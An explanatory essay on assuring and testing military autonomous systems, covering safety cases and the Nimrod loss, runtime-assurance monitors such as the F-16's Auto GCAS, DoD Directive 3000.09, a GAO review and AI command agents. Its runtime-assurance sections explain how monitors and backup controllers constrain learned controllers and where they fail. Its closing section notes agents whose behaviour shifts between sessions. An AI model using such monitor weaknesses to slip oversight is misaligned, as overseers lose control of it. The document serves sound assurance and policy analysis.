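6. They install it on the boat and show that it still meets the requirements there, with suitable arrangements for its remaining errors.

Much of this resembles the data requirements and learning assurance that civil aviation regulators propose. AMLAS also requires engineers to argue that each step was adequate. In stage three, a team that records collecting 5,000 pictures of small boats at night must also explain why 5,000 are enough and why pictures from a southern summer are suitable for a northern winter. Outsiders can then challenge the explanation if it is poor.

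Britain's armed forces have long used contracts to obtain such arguments. Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's standard for managing equipment safety, requires the contractor to provide a *safety case*, which is an assurance case limited to the safety of a system in a given use and environment. Since 2004, the standard has mainly set objectives and left contractors to choose and justify their methods. This suits new technology, because a contractor need not wait for the ministry to prescribe a test for neural networks. However, the approach depends heavily on the quality of the argument and of the people who review it.

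British safety cases usually have to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing them further would cost grossly more than it was worth. For the patrol boat, a second thermal camera that cost £20,000 and halved the risk of hitting a fishing boat would be hard to justify leaving out. A crewed escort might not be reasonable, both because it would cost £3 million a year and because it would remove most of the reason for having an uncrewed boat. Tests can supply estimates of the risks, but deciding what is reasonable takes judgement, which the safety case must justify.

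### The Nimrod safety case

The strongest criticism of safety cases comes from the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had concluded that the type was safe to fly.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review. According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the safety case with the ministry's Nimrod project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, which quotes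 the review.

Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the aircraft's original design and modifications from the 1960s onwards created a risk that fuel would touch 400-degree pipes in the bottom of the fuselage. The review also reported that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in its analysis "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Engineers had wrongly rated the hazard covering this kind of fire as "improbable".

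Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That is weak evidence of safety. If a hypothetical fleet had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire, the 3/*n* rule would give 95% confidence only that the fire rate was below one per 100,000 hours. At 10,000 flying hours a year, that could still mean a fire every ten years. The Nimrod's modifications weakened the evidence further, because the early flights had tested the aircraft without them.

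Engineers who believe the conclusion before they start may treat the safety case as paperwork. In *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a 2013 speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave said that outsourcing the Nimrod safety case had produced a large amount of paper declaring an unsafe aircraft safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes an earlier remark by the judge Lord Cullen that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The article puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million.

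An assurance case for the patrol boat could fail in the same way. The navy would already have bought the boats, the contractor would want the next certificate, and daylight patrols would have gone well for a year. A team that began with the claim "the boat is safe at night" might stop looking once it had filled in evidence under all four headings. It could easily miss the radar reflectors, which do not appear under any of them.

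### Remedies and the evidence for them

In *The folly of 'paper safety'*, Risktec, a risk consultancy, summarises Haddon-Cave's proposals. He wanted organisations to write safety cases in-house and call them "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the cases to be succinct, easy to understand, accessible and proportionate, and to use few documents. In his December statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority, which became the Military Aviation Authority.

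Some of these remedies are harder to apply to learned software. A navy that writes its own assurance case for the boat will understand the argument better than one that buys it from consultants, but the contractor may hold the training data and most of the expertise. The six stages of AMLAS also produce a lot of documents. Keeping the main argument short and the records separate would help, as long as reviewers still read the records.

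Another remedy is to have someone argue that the system is unsafe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in 2011 that people asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She preferred to have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe. Defeaters add some of this scrutiny to an assurance case, but a defeater may be weak if the same person writes and answers it. The navy could instead give the task to a separate team and judge that team by the faults it finds. It is impossible to know whether such a team would have questioned the word "improbable" in the Nimrod analysis, although hot pipes near fuel would have been an obvious hazard to examine.

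There is little good evidence that assurance cases improve decisions. The Department of Defense lists benefits such as clearer communication and earlier discovery of faults, but does not cite a comparison of programmes with and without assurance cases. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), written for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Their work is useful for learning what experienced people believe, but it can't show how many accidents assurance cases prevent. Organisations that write careful assurance cases may also be more careful in general.

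The Nimrod review is mixed evidence. It shows that a safety case can give false assurance at considerable expense. Yet Haddon-Cave thought that preparing the case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and he recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. A more direct test, much cheaper than most weapons trials, would have two groups review the same system with known faults, one group using an assurance case and the other using ordinary test reports, and compare how many faults each found.

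### Where the requirements go

Both methods still need requirements. The patrol boat's certificate specifies a task, a minimum distance, an acceptable failure rate and a list of conditions. Someone had to choose all of these before the decisive trials. The top claim in its assurance case includes the words "acceptably safe", and someone must decide what is acceptable before the argument can begin. The second stage of AMLAS consists of writing requirements for the network.

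Tate and colleagues acknowledged that dependability "is assessed against requirements", and that developers would have to capture those requirements in a form that supports the answer key. The companion volume's process for working out licences begins with a system specification. For an autonomous lorry, the process turns "stops at red lights" into a requirement that the brakes stop the vehicle within a stated distance of the light. In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) expected that some kind of certification, licensing or acceptance testing would always remain.

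Certifying task by task changes when officials write the requirements and how much those requirements must cover. Under the traditional method, the navy would have to define safe behaviour in open water, at night and in harbour before signing the contract. With certificates, it can define a safe pass in open water first and postpone the harbour until engineers have watched an early boat there. An incomplete definition for the harbour then delays only the harbour certificate and does not affect the daylight patrols. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can write complete requirements in advance, because the navy needs to complete only those for the next task. It helps less with test coverage, because the boat can still encounter an untested combination of conditions within its certified limits.

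An assurance case also lets people challenge the requirements themselves. A test report on the boat would have recorded that it detected all 60 craft. In the assurance case, someone had to write down why those craft represented the fishing fleet, and a reviewer could disagree. Operational testers might have found the same problem at sea, but only if their trials included wooden boats without reflectors.

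Postponing requirements also makes it tempting again to set a standard that the machine already meets. Tate and colleagues accepted that the capability that first justified fielding might differ from the threshold in the original requirements, and thought developers, testers and users would "know when they see it". A navy that has bought 40 boats and can use them only in daylight will be under pressure to decide soon that they are good enough for night use. The department also notes that task-based certification assumes the system will improve over time. The contract needs to specify who pays for boats left idle at night if they are never certified for night use.

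## Verifying a limit on behaviour at run time

Officials certify a boat before it goes to sea, but the boat must then stay within its limits without their help. One way to enforce such a limit is *runtime assurance*, in which engineers add a small, separately verified program that overrides the main software when it is about to break the limit.

The arrangement has four parts. The *main controller* normally controls the vehicle, and it may be a neural network that nobody has fully verified. The *monitor* checks the vehicle's state and the main controller's next command against the limit. The *backup controller* performs one simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. The *switching rule* determines which controller's command reaches the engine and brakes. The Department of Defense describes the arrangement as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy.

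The design grew out of the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software in a running system without a faulty upgrade causing an accident. The standards body ASTM International later turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard's first edition as based on Simplex. That edition allows several backups side by side, such as one for avoiding other aircraft and one for avoiding the ground. The second edition also allows filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

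### The safety condition

A monitor must act before a vehicle breaks the limit, while there is still time to prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but which no driver could stop in time. The monitor must therefore distinguish *allowed* states, in which the vehicle has not broken the limit, from *safe* states, in which the backup can still prevent it from ever doing so.

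Let *x* be the vehicle's state (here, its position and speed), *A* the set of allowed states and *S* the set of safe ones. Every safe state is also allowed, so *S* lies inside *A*. If *F*(*x*, *u*) is the state one step after command *u*, the switching rule is:

- if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*, carry out the main controller's command *u*;
- otherwise, carry out the backup's command.

If the vehicle starts in *S*, it never leaves *S*, however badly the main controller behaves. Any command that passes the check leaves the vehicle in *S*. If a command fails the check, the backup takes over and, by the definition of *S*, keeps the vehicle there. This proof assumes that the engineers' model of the vehicle is accurate.

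Engineers can work out *S* beforehand as a formula, or have the vehicle's computer simulate the backup manoeuvre before accepting each command. A formula is quick to check but hard to find for a complicated vehicle. A simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its errors grow the further ahead it runs. The backup manoeuvre must end somewhere safe. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup might end in a circle at a safe height.

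### Braking 30 metres from an obstacle

Suppose an uncrewed lorry travels at 10 m/s. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 2 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 5 + 25 = 30 metres.

The monitor must therefore act before an obstacle is 30 metres away. At any speed *v*, the lorry is in *S* if its distance from the obstacle, *d*, satisfies

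*d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/4 + *m*,

where *m* is a margin for error. If the speedometer may read 0.5 m/s too low, the true speed could be 10.5 m/s and the stopping distance 32.8 metres. A range sensor that may overstate distances by two metres brings the total to 34.8. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the lorry also travels about a metre between checks. The monitor should therefore brake at about 36 metres.

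On a wet road that halves the braking force, the lorry would need 55 metres to stop. If the monitor still braked at 36 metres, the lorry would hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Topcu and colleagues warned that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which here includes the road surface. The engineers could assume the road is always wet, which would make the lorry slow, or measure the grip, which would add another sensor to verify.

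### A small component with a requirement

The lorry's monitor suits the traditional method well. "Apply full braking whenever *d* is less than 0.5*v* + *v*²/4 + 6" is a complete requirement that an official can put in a contract. A programmer can implement it in a few lines, and an inspector can trace each line to the requirement. Because the rule has only two inputs, testers can try closely spaced values of both or prove that the program is correct. Retraining the main controller doesn't change the rule. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore need not verify the limit again after each update, and that verifying it becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex. The objections about incomplete requirements, tracing, coverage and change are much weaker for this one behaviour.

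Verification can also take much less testing. Suppose an army wants less than one collision in 100,000 hours. Showing this directly takes about 300,000 hours without a collision, by the 3/*n* rule. The army could instead show that the main controller gives a dangerous command less than once in 100 hours, which takes 300 hours. It would also have to show that the monitor and brakes fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, which takes 3,000 staged emergencies, or 250 hours at five minutes each. Multiplying the two rates gives one collision in 100,000 hours, although the army can be only 90% sure that both rates hold, instead of the 95% it would get from the direct test. The calculation also assumes that the brakes work as well in the emergencies the controller really causes as in the staged ones.

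By the same arithmetic, if the main controller gave a dangerous command every hour, there could be a collision every 1,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller.

Hobbs and colleagues also ask "who checks the checker?", and part of their answer is to verify each component under stated assumptions. For example, the sensor team shows that its distances are accurate to within two metres, and the monitor team proves that the lorry stops in time if they are. If someone later fits a cheaper sensor with an error of five metres, the proof no longer applies, and engineers can see why from the recorded assumptions. The extra components can still fail, and they give an attacker more to interfere with, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the job alone.

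### The F-16's ground-collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

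Auto GCAS entered service in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system takes control. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

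Preventing collisions was the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot in a study thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

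The designers therefore had to define "unnecessary". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the results to decide that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last moment at which it would work. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses about 220 metres of height in that time.

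A more cautious system could save fewer people. Suppose one version would prevent 99% of these crashes when switched on, but would annoy a fifth of pilots into switching it off. It would prevent only about 79% of the crashes overall, while a version that would prevent 98% and that every pilot left on would prevent the full 98%.

Testers could stage the emergency whenever they liked. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. Even if all of them succeeded, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 530 recoveries. Collecting that evidence from real emergencies would have taken far longer, since the fleet has had about one recorded save a year.

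The anti-crash system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, which a Lockheed Martin executive gave when announcing a sale to Israel (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same count, so either there have been no more saves since then or nobody has updated the figure.

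Some of these pilots might have survived anyway. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025 in an F-16 without the system. He fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, woke when another pilot called him repeatedly, and flew home. The count also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind. The saves alone cannot confirm that figure, but a dozen are good evidence that the system works in service.

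### The X-62A

In Auto GCAS, the main controller is a human pilot, and the system uses no machine learning. The X-62A, the Air Force's modified F-16 for testing autonomy software, is closer to a highly autonomous system because learned software flies it.

When the aircraft exceeds a set limit, its safety trip system disconnects the experimental software and returns control to the ordinary flight controls and a safety pilot. The pilots aboard can also disconnect the software. The 21 test flights included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. DARPA said the safety pilots did not have to switch off the software during the dogfights.

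A later blog post, MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), says that the software evaded a missile while two pilots kept their hands off the controls. Despite the title, both the missile and the missile warning were simulated. The report is harder to assess because MiGFlug sells flights in military jets and there is no official confirmation of its account.

The X-62A supports using runtime assurance during testing, which is the main use that the Department of Defense's guidebook describes. It is weaker evidence for a drone with nobody aboard, because the X-62A still has a person as the final backup. Auto GCAS has an automatic backup but a human main controller, so neither example shows that an automatic monitor and backup can safely contain a learned controller on their own. Civilian research comes closer to showing this. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026)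 counts an aircraft that taxis under a neural network's control as a success of runtime assurance, but taxiing is much simpler than air combat.

### What the monitor can detect

A monitor can enforce a distance only if that distance is measured correctly. If the lorry finds obstacles with a camera and a neural network, and the network misclassifies a grey concrete block as road, the monitor will report that the road is clear even though its own calculation is correct. The small verified component then depends on a large unverified one. The Department of Defense's guidebook has a similar problem because it recommends a deterministic wrapper but also suggests that machine learning may help to detect anomalies.

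A safety limit often requires less perception than the mission does. The lorry needs a network to tell a tank from a bus, but it should stop for both, and a laser scanner can measure the distance to either without identifying it. Engineers can give the scanner a testable requirement, such as detecting any solid object more than 30 centimetres wide at 60 metres. Auto GCAS needs even less perception, since it looks up the terrain on a stored map.

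Simple inputs also fail. The scanner may report tall grass as a wall, and a map will not show a mast put up last week. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed. Auto GCAS also checks its own inputs and does not start a recovery if it detects a failure in a supporting system, because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can still fly the aircraft when Auto GCAS is unavailable, but an uncrewed lorry would have to stop whenever its scanner failed, and the monitor would need an independent way to detect the failure.

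### When stopping is dangerous

The proof also requires a backup action that is always safe. In peacetime, a lorry can simply stop, but under artillery fire stopping may be the most dangerous thing it can do. An aircraft that pulls up to avoid a hill may climb into view of an enemy missile battery. Engineers can't calculate how an enemy will respond the way they can calculate how a lorry brakes, so there may be no set of states in which the vehicle is sure to survive.

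Auto GCAS partly handles this by letting the pilot choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. For an uncrewed vehicle, somebody has to make that choice beforehand. But its limits do not have to protect the vehicle. An army that cares most about its own soldiers and nearby civilians could require a damaged drone to come down in an empty field, even if that destroys it. This backup can work under fire if an empty field is within reach.

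Limits can still conflict. Suppose a drone is about to hit a hillside and can avoid it only by leaving its permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe two designs. In a modular design, separate monitors each propose a manoeuvre and a switch deals with the most urgent danger first, so the drone misses the hill but leaves the area. An integrated design considers both limits together and might find an earlier turn that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The modular monitors are easier to verify individually, but much of the difficulty then lies in verifying the switch, and someone still has to decide how it ranks the dangers.

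### Too many interventions

A monitor can keep a lorry safe but also prevent it from delivering anything. With no margin for error, the formula allows a speed of 8 m/s when the road ahead is clear for 20 metres, but only 4 m/s when it is clear for six. An enemy who knew the rule could stop a convoy by putting cardboard boxes in the road.

The lorry may also *chatter*, or switch rapidly between controllers. It brakes at the edge of *S*, slows slightly, and is safe again. The main controller then accelerates, and the monitor brakes once more. One remedy is to leave the backup in control until the danger has clearly passed, as Auto GCAS does.

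Another is a filter that changes the main controller's command as little as possible. At each moment, it carries out the safe command closest to the one the main controller requested. To see how this works, ignore the brakes' delay, so the lorry needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s. Let *s* be the spare distance beyond that, and suppose the filter never lets *s* shrink by more than half its current value per second. At 10 m/s with acceleration *u*, the spare distance changes at a rate of −10 − 5*u*, since the lorry is approaching the obstacle and any acceleration lengthens its stopping distance. The filter therefore requires

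−10 − 5*u* ≥ −*s*/2, or *u* ≤ *s*/10 − 2.

With 20 metres to spare, the lorry may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 10 metres to spare, it must slow by at least 1 m/s every second, and with none it must brake fully. The intervention starts earlier than an emergency stop and is gentler. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* applies this kind of filter, a *control barrier function*, to the X-62A.

Developers can also train the main controller with the monitor switched on, so that the controller learns to avoid interventions, although Hobbs and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how best to do this. Finally, an army's contract can limit how often the monitor intervenes, for example to once per 100 kilometres on a stated set of routes. Testers would then have to check the main controller on those routes, and would face the usual problems of coverage.

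### Lawful targets

Runtime assurance helps least with the decision to attack. The backup is simple because a drone can nearly always hold its fire, although soldiers who depend on it for protection may suffer if it does. *S* is hard to define because no formula based on position and speed can distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who is not, or determine whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

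A monitor can, however, enforce limits that a commander has set after considering those questions. She might allow a drone to fire one missile at vehicles inside a square two kilometres wide, between 04:00 and 04:30. The monitor can check the time, the place and the number of missiles, and block any shot she has not authorised. As with braking, it must allow for movement after the decision, because a lorry moving at 15 m/s can travel 300 metres if the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive. To be sure of hitting the lorry inside the square, the drone should fire only at vehicles at least 300 metres from the edge, which limits it to about half the square.

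These limits can prevent many unlawful attacks if the commander has good reason to believe that only military vehicles will be in the square. But the monitor cannot detect when the recogniser has mistaken a bus for a military lorry, so the drone could satisfy every constraint and still destroy a bus. The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore goes too far when it says that runtime assurance "ensures the ethical deployment" of autonomous systems by enforcing predefined safety constraints.

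## What the rules for autonomous weapons require and what programmes do

The main American rule for deciding whether an autonomous weapon is fit to field is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed systems, mines and cyber weapons, so it does not apply to an unmanned submarine that surveys a channel, even if the submarine chooses its own route.

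### Two reviews by senior officials

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Before development, these officials check that the design will let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will break off an attack or ask an operator if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action, that the legal review is complete,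 and that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that protect occupied bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attack
- supervised weapons that protect drones
- weapons such as jammers that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The supervised weapons may choose only objects as targets, and an operator must be able to stop them. A Patriot battery that fired automatically at incoming missiles would probably be exempt, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through the testing that the directive requires.

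Whether a weapon needs a senior review also depends on how its owners intend to use it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) noted that some weapons that can act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones. Suppose a drone can choose its own targets, but its operator selects each one. If the enemy jams the radio link, commanders may want to let the drone choose. They need specific approval, and testers may have tried the drone only with an operator in control.

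The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review, so on a plain reading those rules still apply. But a waiver would remove the senior officials' check that the service had followed them.

There is little public evidence of how strict the reviews are in practice. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review set out in the directive's 2012 version, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. At a briefing in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual weapons. Few weapons may have needed a review, or the reviews may have been secret.

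### How far the directive answers the argument

The directive requires testers to gain "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Programmes must therefore validate the weapon as well as verify it against written requirements. This applies to every purchasing route, including the quicker ones.

For artificial intelligence, though, testers must show that it is "robust according to design requirements". If the requirements for a drone's vehicle recogniser cover rain, dust and dusk but omit snow, a recogniser that fails in snow could still meet that standard. The directive's demand for realistic conditions might expose the fault, but only if the testers thought of snow or happened to test in it.

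The directive gives less guidance on how to specify correct behaviour. It requires the under secretary for research to oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, it calls for testable requirements only for putting the department's ethical principles into practice. Otherwise it relies heavily on what commanders and operators intend. That works for limits a commander can state, such as an area and a time, but a tester cannot use it to judge whether a particular attack inside that area was a good decision.

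The department's ethical principles also call for AI to be "traceable", meaning that staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its data sources and design procedures. Developers can meet this by keeping good records of how they trained a network, but those records do not let them connect a weight in the network to a requirement. The directive separately calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can explain, but does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

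The directive requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning unplanned behaviour that arises from interactions. For example, 20 drones that each give way to any drone on their right might circle indefinitely and never reach their target. Testers could find this by simulating the whole group, but not by testing one drone. The directive sets no failure rate, confidence level, or required number of simulations or live trials. It leaves the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. A rate of one in 1,000 and a rate of one in a million could both satisfy that definition.

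The directive is most detailed about systems that change after acceptance. Changes made after initial operational testing must go through appropriate further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must also identify and test each new *operating state* (a description of the system's status). Changes in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

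This suits a drone with distinct modes. If it can search, follow, attack, return or land, it has 20 possible switches from one mode to another. Adding a sixth mode, in which the drone waits for its radio link to recover, creates ten more switches to examine. If engineers instead retrain its recogniser, the drone may attack different vehicles while keeping the same modes and switches. The general rule on changes would still apply, but testers could not tell from the list of modes that the drone had changed.

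A modified weapon also needs a new review by senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those they approved. Nobody could hold two such reviews for every overnight update. Whether overnight updates are practical therefore depends largely on how broadly the original approval described the weapon and who decides whether a change is substantial.

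### What the 2024 manual adds

The directive leaves most test methods to other documents. One is the Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which took effect on 9 December 2024.

The manual gives testers more control over the evidence about learned components by separating data into four sets. Developers train the recogniser on one set of pictures and tune it on another. They share a third set with the testers so both can measure the finished model in the same way. Developers never see the fourth set, which must include unfamiliar examples as well as ordinary ones.

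Testers must also consider that two training runs on identical data may produce different models. A good score for one model is therefore weak evidence about another trained from scratch, even on the same data. To investigate such differences, testers need the models and the training data, and the manual tells them to work with the programme manager to get access written into the contract.

Testers measure how often the system performs unintended tasks and whether users can predict what it will do, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is expected to work. They also test the system against attackers who might corrupt the training data or craft inputs that deceive the model.

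The manual's requirements come close to an assurance case. Testers must define the full range of operating conditions, collect evidence, and develop a "rationale" for how the system performs across that range. A tester with results from 300 flights must therefore explain why those flights are informative about other conditions. But the manual does not require claims, defeaters or an independent challenge to the argument. Training also remains based on requirements, since developers repeat it until the model reaches performance figures set "during the requirements management process".

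The manual's largest gap is that it concentrates on networks that learn from labelled examples and excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text or plans, until test procedures mature. It is unclear whether the department has amended or replaced the manual since 2024.

### The overdue update

At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reported. He cited new capabilities, the threat and lessons from the war with Iran, and said he expected the policy to change more often in future.

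President Trump ordered the update on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and told it to review the directive every year after that. In late July, Tan still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version since. The 2023 text is out of date in at least one respect, because its cybersecurity check for weapons uses the manual for JCIDS, the requirements process that the department abolished in 2025.

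The White House defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If a new directive adopted this definition, testers could no longer call the recogniser robust just because its requirements omitted snow. They would have to choose some conditions that the requirements didn't list and decide how much loss of performance to tolerate in them. The White House also asked for standard methods of testing AI by early October 2026 and for a national security test range, if Congress pays for it.

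### British policy and legal reviews

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the ministry, whether or not it is in a weapon. It would therefore cover an unarmed survey submarine that used AI, as well as software that only advises a commander. The ministry wants scrutiny to be proportionate to risk, and each of its major organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI.

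British contractors usually also have to produce a safety case, which gives reviewers an argument to challenge. Such an argument can fail badly, as the Nimrod aircraft's did. Under the American directive, officials instead verify that the service has completed a list of steps.

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI are much closer to the American principles. Both call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life but don't specify how much testing is enough.

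Weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Britain has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

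Lawyers need test results to apply Article 36, although it does not prescribe any tests. Suppose a drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones 0.1% of the time in open desert and 20% of the time in towns. A lawyer might approve it for the desert and forbid its use in towns. If the testers had never flown it over a town, she would have no figure to support that restriction. A legal review therefore has the same gaps as the tests behind it, and retraining the drone's recognition software may make both out of date.

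### Ten AI projects

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of AI projects at the Department of Defense. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, describes a survey of ten officials involved in ten projects. The projects, some at an early stage, included weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

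The GAO compared the ten projects with six principles for responsible AI from the department's 2021 memorandum. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow them. However, four officials said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after fielding. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, but this count is hard to interpret because a team that found no risks may not have looked for them.

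Ten answers are too few to establish how common these problems are among the department's more than 300 AI projects. Even if the GAO had chosen the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may also have a colleague who is planning it. Still, monitoring needs data links, staff and money, which are harder to add late. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of autonomous weapons, but the story does not identify which of the ten projects, if any, fall under it.

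Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the 2021 memorandum is not a binding instruction. The office that teaches programmes about the principles was also understaffed. By February 2026, the department had filled three of the ten posts it authorised in 2023. The GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and clarify the duties of the office that oversees AI policy. The department agreed, but had not made the changes by 22 October.

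### AI agents in command posts

Agent Network, one of the department's fastest-moving uses of AI, may fall outside both American documents. The department announced it in June 2026 as a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, and software that only offers options may be covered by that exclusion. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI, on which such agents probably depend. Other test rules would still apply, but the department wrote these two documents specifically for autonomy and AI.

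Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, interviewed experts and concluded that established practice relies on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. Testers assume that they can bound the system's possible behaviour and its inputs, and that its connections to other systems are fixed. They assume that it behaves repeatably, that its objectives stay the same and that earlier evidence still applies. They also assume that results for its parts hold for the whole system, and that people can supervise it.

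Repeatability shows why an agent is harder to test than a recogniser. A recogniser gives one answer to each picture, whereas an agent may search a database, read a report, question another agent and then draw up a plan. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all 20 right only about 67% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Errors usually aren't independent, because the result of each step becomes the input to the next. For example, an agent that misreads the date of a report in step two may reason correctly from the wrong date in the remaining 18 steps.

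An agent's behaviour can also change without a software update, because the agent may keep notes from one session to the next and act on them. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent is not the same test article from one week to the next. Its owners could erase the notes before every mission, but the agent would lose any useful information in them.

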